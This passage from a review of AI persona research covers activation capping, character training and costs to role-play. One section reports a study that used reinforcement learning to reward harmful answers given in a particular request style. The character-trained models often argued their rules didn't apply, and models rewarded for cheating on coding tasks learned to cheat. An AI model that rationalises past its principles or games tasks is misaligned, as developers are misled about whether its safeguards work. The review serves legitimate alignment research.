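In the conversation with the insider-trading broker, capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. With the isolated user, it kept offering emotional support while encouraging contact with other people. These are hopeful signs that a cap can leave some of a role's manner in place. But a cap can only correct movement along the axis it uses, and in ContextEcho, restoring a model's position on that axis didn't restore its answers.

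The v in the formula can be a direction other than the Assistant Axis. If it were a direction that separated Marie Curie from other characters, the same floor could in principle keep a model close to Curie. Lu and colleagues tested only directions that measure closeness to the assistant, so how well this would work is unknown.

### Training the character in

Character training makes a persona the model's default, so it doesn't need protecting from a different one. Maiya and colleagues trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, on 11 characters, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a malicious one. They then gave each model 500 ordinary prompts with an added instruction to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier predicted the model's character from each reply.

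Models whose character came from a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant. Steering a model's internal activity worked much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the most recognisable on average. A judge model rated them more coherent than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma.

The comparison with prompting is slightly unfair. A model told to be sarcastic and then told to stop is doing what the user asked when it stops. A model trained to be sarcastic has no role to drop, because sarcasm is part of its default character. Training therefore makes a character sturdier, but it also makes an unwanted one, such as the malicious assistant among the 11, harder to remove.

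Another test measured whether an out-of-character reply would pull the trained model back to ordinary assistant behavior. The original model, before any character training, answered the first message as an ordinary assistant, and the trained model then answered the user's request for more. The classifier scored the full method between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1, but only 0.66 to 0.84 when the model had learned from a teacher's replies and not from its own reflections and conversations with itself. That second stage of training evidently helps a model stay in character despite contrary evidence in the context.

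That result covers only one contrary reply, but a real conversation may contain fifty. The best evidence for longer dialogues comes from the OSPD study, in which training a model on its own long conversations greatly slowed the loss of its persona over 60 turns.

Character training seems to improve some abilities and weaken others, even if the average hardly changes. Maiya and colleagues report that only the malicious character lost noticeable ability, but in their results Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one. The standard error was about 1.2, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The same two characters raised Qwen's score on another test, WinoGrande, by more than ten points.

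### When later training works against the character

A trained character can also weaken if developers later reward behaviour that contradicts it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules, including rules against causing harm and against gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers, but only when the request came in a particular style.

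After 60 steps of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. When the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts, the character-trained models' rate still reached 65%. Character training slowed the change about as much without the rule against harm as with it, so learning that rule didn't cause the delay.

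Character training affected how the models reasoned before giving harmful answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was a small weapon. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. A developer who saw a model reasoning about its principles might wrongly conclude that the principles were working.

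Some effects of the character training survived further training. Rewarding harmful answers raised the rate of lying less in the character-trained models than in the original. In separate training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models learned to cheat on code but still cheated less often on simple written tasks. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference to these results.

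Reminding the models of their constitution did not bring back their refusals, whether the reminder was in the instructions or at the start of the model's own reasoning. A reminder did slow the fading of the persona of a student with ADHD, but that description had only lost influence, whereas here training had rewarded the opposite behaviour. Text had a similar limit against the Hitler persona, where ordinary assistant answers restored little of the model's alignment once Berczi and colleagues had trained the persona in thoroughly.

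*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds the persona in earlier, during pre-training. Its constitution has 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and relationships. Every version of the model then receives the same fine-tuning, so comparing them can show whether starting earlier makes a difference.

### What a steadier character costs

A model that stays close to its default may be worse at playing someone else. If Lu and colleagues' floor lies above most of the roles they recorded, capping would make a gentle ghost or a comic pirate behave more like a consultant. None of their four ability tests involves sustained role-play, and the emotional-intelligence test has only 171 questions.

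A cap meant to stop a model from playing a persona could also weaken its storytelling. *Many Are My Names* identifies features inside a model that shift its replies between an assistant's voice and a narrative one when researchers strengthen or weaken them. Changing these features also moves the model along a direction built like the Assistant Axis. The paper suggests that playing a persona and telling a story may rely partly on the same mechanisms.

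Some roles need emotions that a default assistant tends to tone down. In an example from *PERSONA* (2026), a model playing someone who felt overwhelmed wrote a composed, well-organised message proposing to postpone. When steering varied with the situation, the model's reply conveyed stress more convincingly. On general-knowledge questions, the same method predicted almost no adjustment. Steering only when the situation calls for it might therefore avoid some of the drawbacks of a permanent cap, although one good example is weak evidence.

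Training can also weaken a character. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for correct answers to problems such as mathematics exercises. This training made accuracy depend less on the persona in the system prompt, but a score for consistent role-play fell from 3.19 to 3.06. The reward doesn't measure how a character talks, so training preserves a style only if it helps the model answer correctly.

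The loss was small, and Oh and colleagues avoided it by putting a randomly chosen persona in front of each training problem. The role-play score rose to 3.41, and accuracy varied less between personas. On a harder set of problems, the model's accuracy with its worst persona was 82% of its accuracy with its best, compared with 68% after the usual training. These tests measure how well a model adopts a persona and works with it, but they don't show whether the persona would last for a hundred turns.

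Training a cautious character can have a narrower side effect. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), models kept their general knowledge after learning to avoid risks, but the larger Gemma model became somewhat too cautious about bets in its favour.

A model can also be both warm and safe, as Claude Opus 4.5 was in the long conversation with Lee. A developer who suppressed every warm reply would remove something users value and might not make the model safer.

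In *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, mentors and supportive friends improved people's mood in the short term, whatever their psychological vulnerabilities. Romantic companions had mixed results. The average change in mood was +0.82 for people whose main difficulty was anxiety and −0.12 for those with several overlapping risks, though neither figure was statistically significant at the usual level. Antagonistic characters were associated with the lowest moods. The study recommends closer monitoring of people who prefer romantic or antagonistic companions, which an operator could do while keeping the character.
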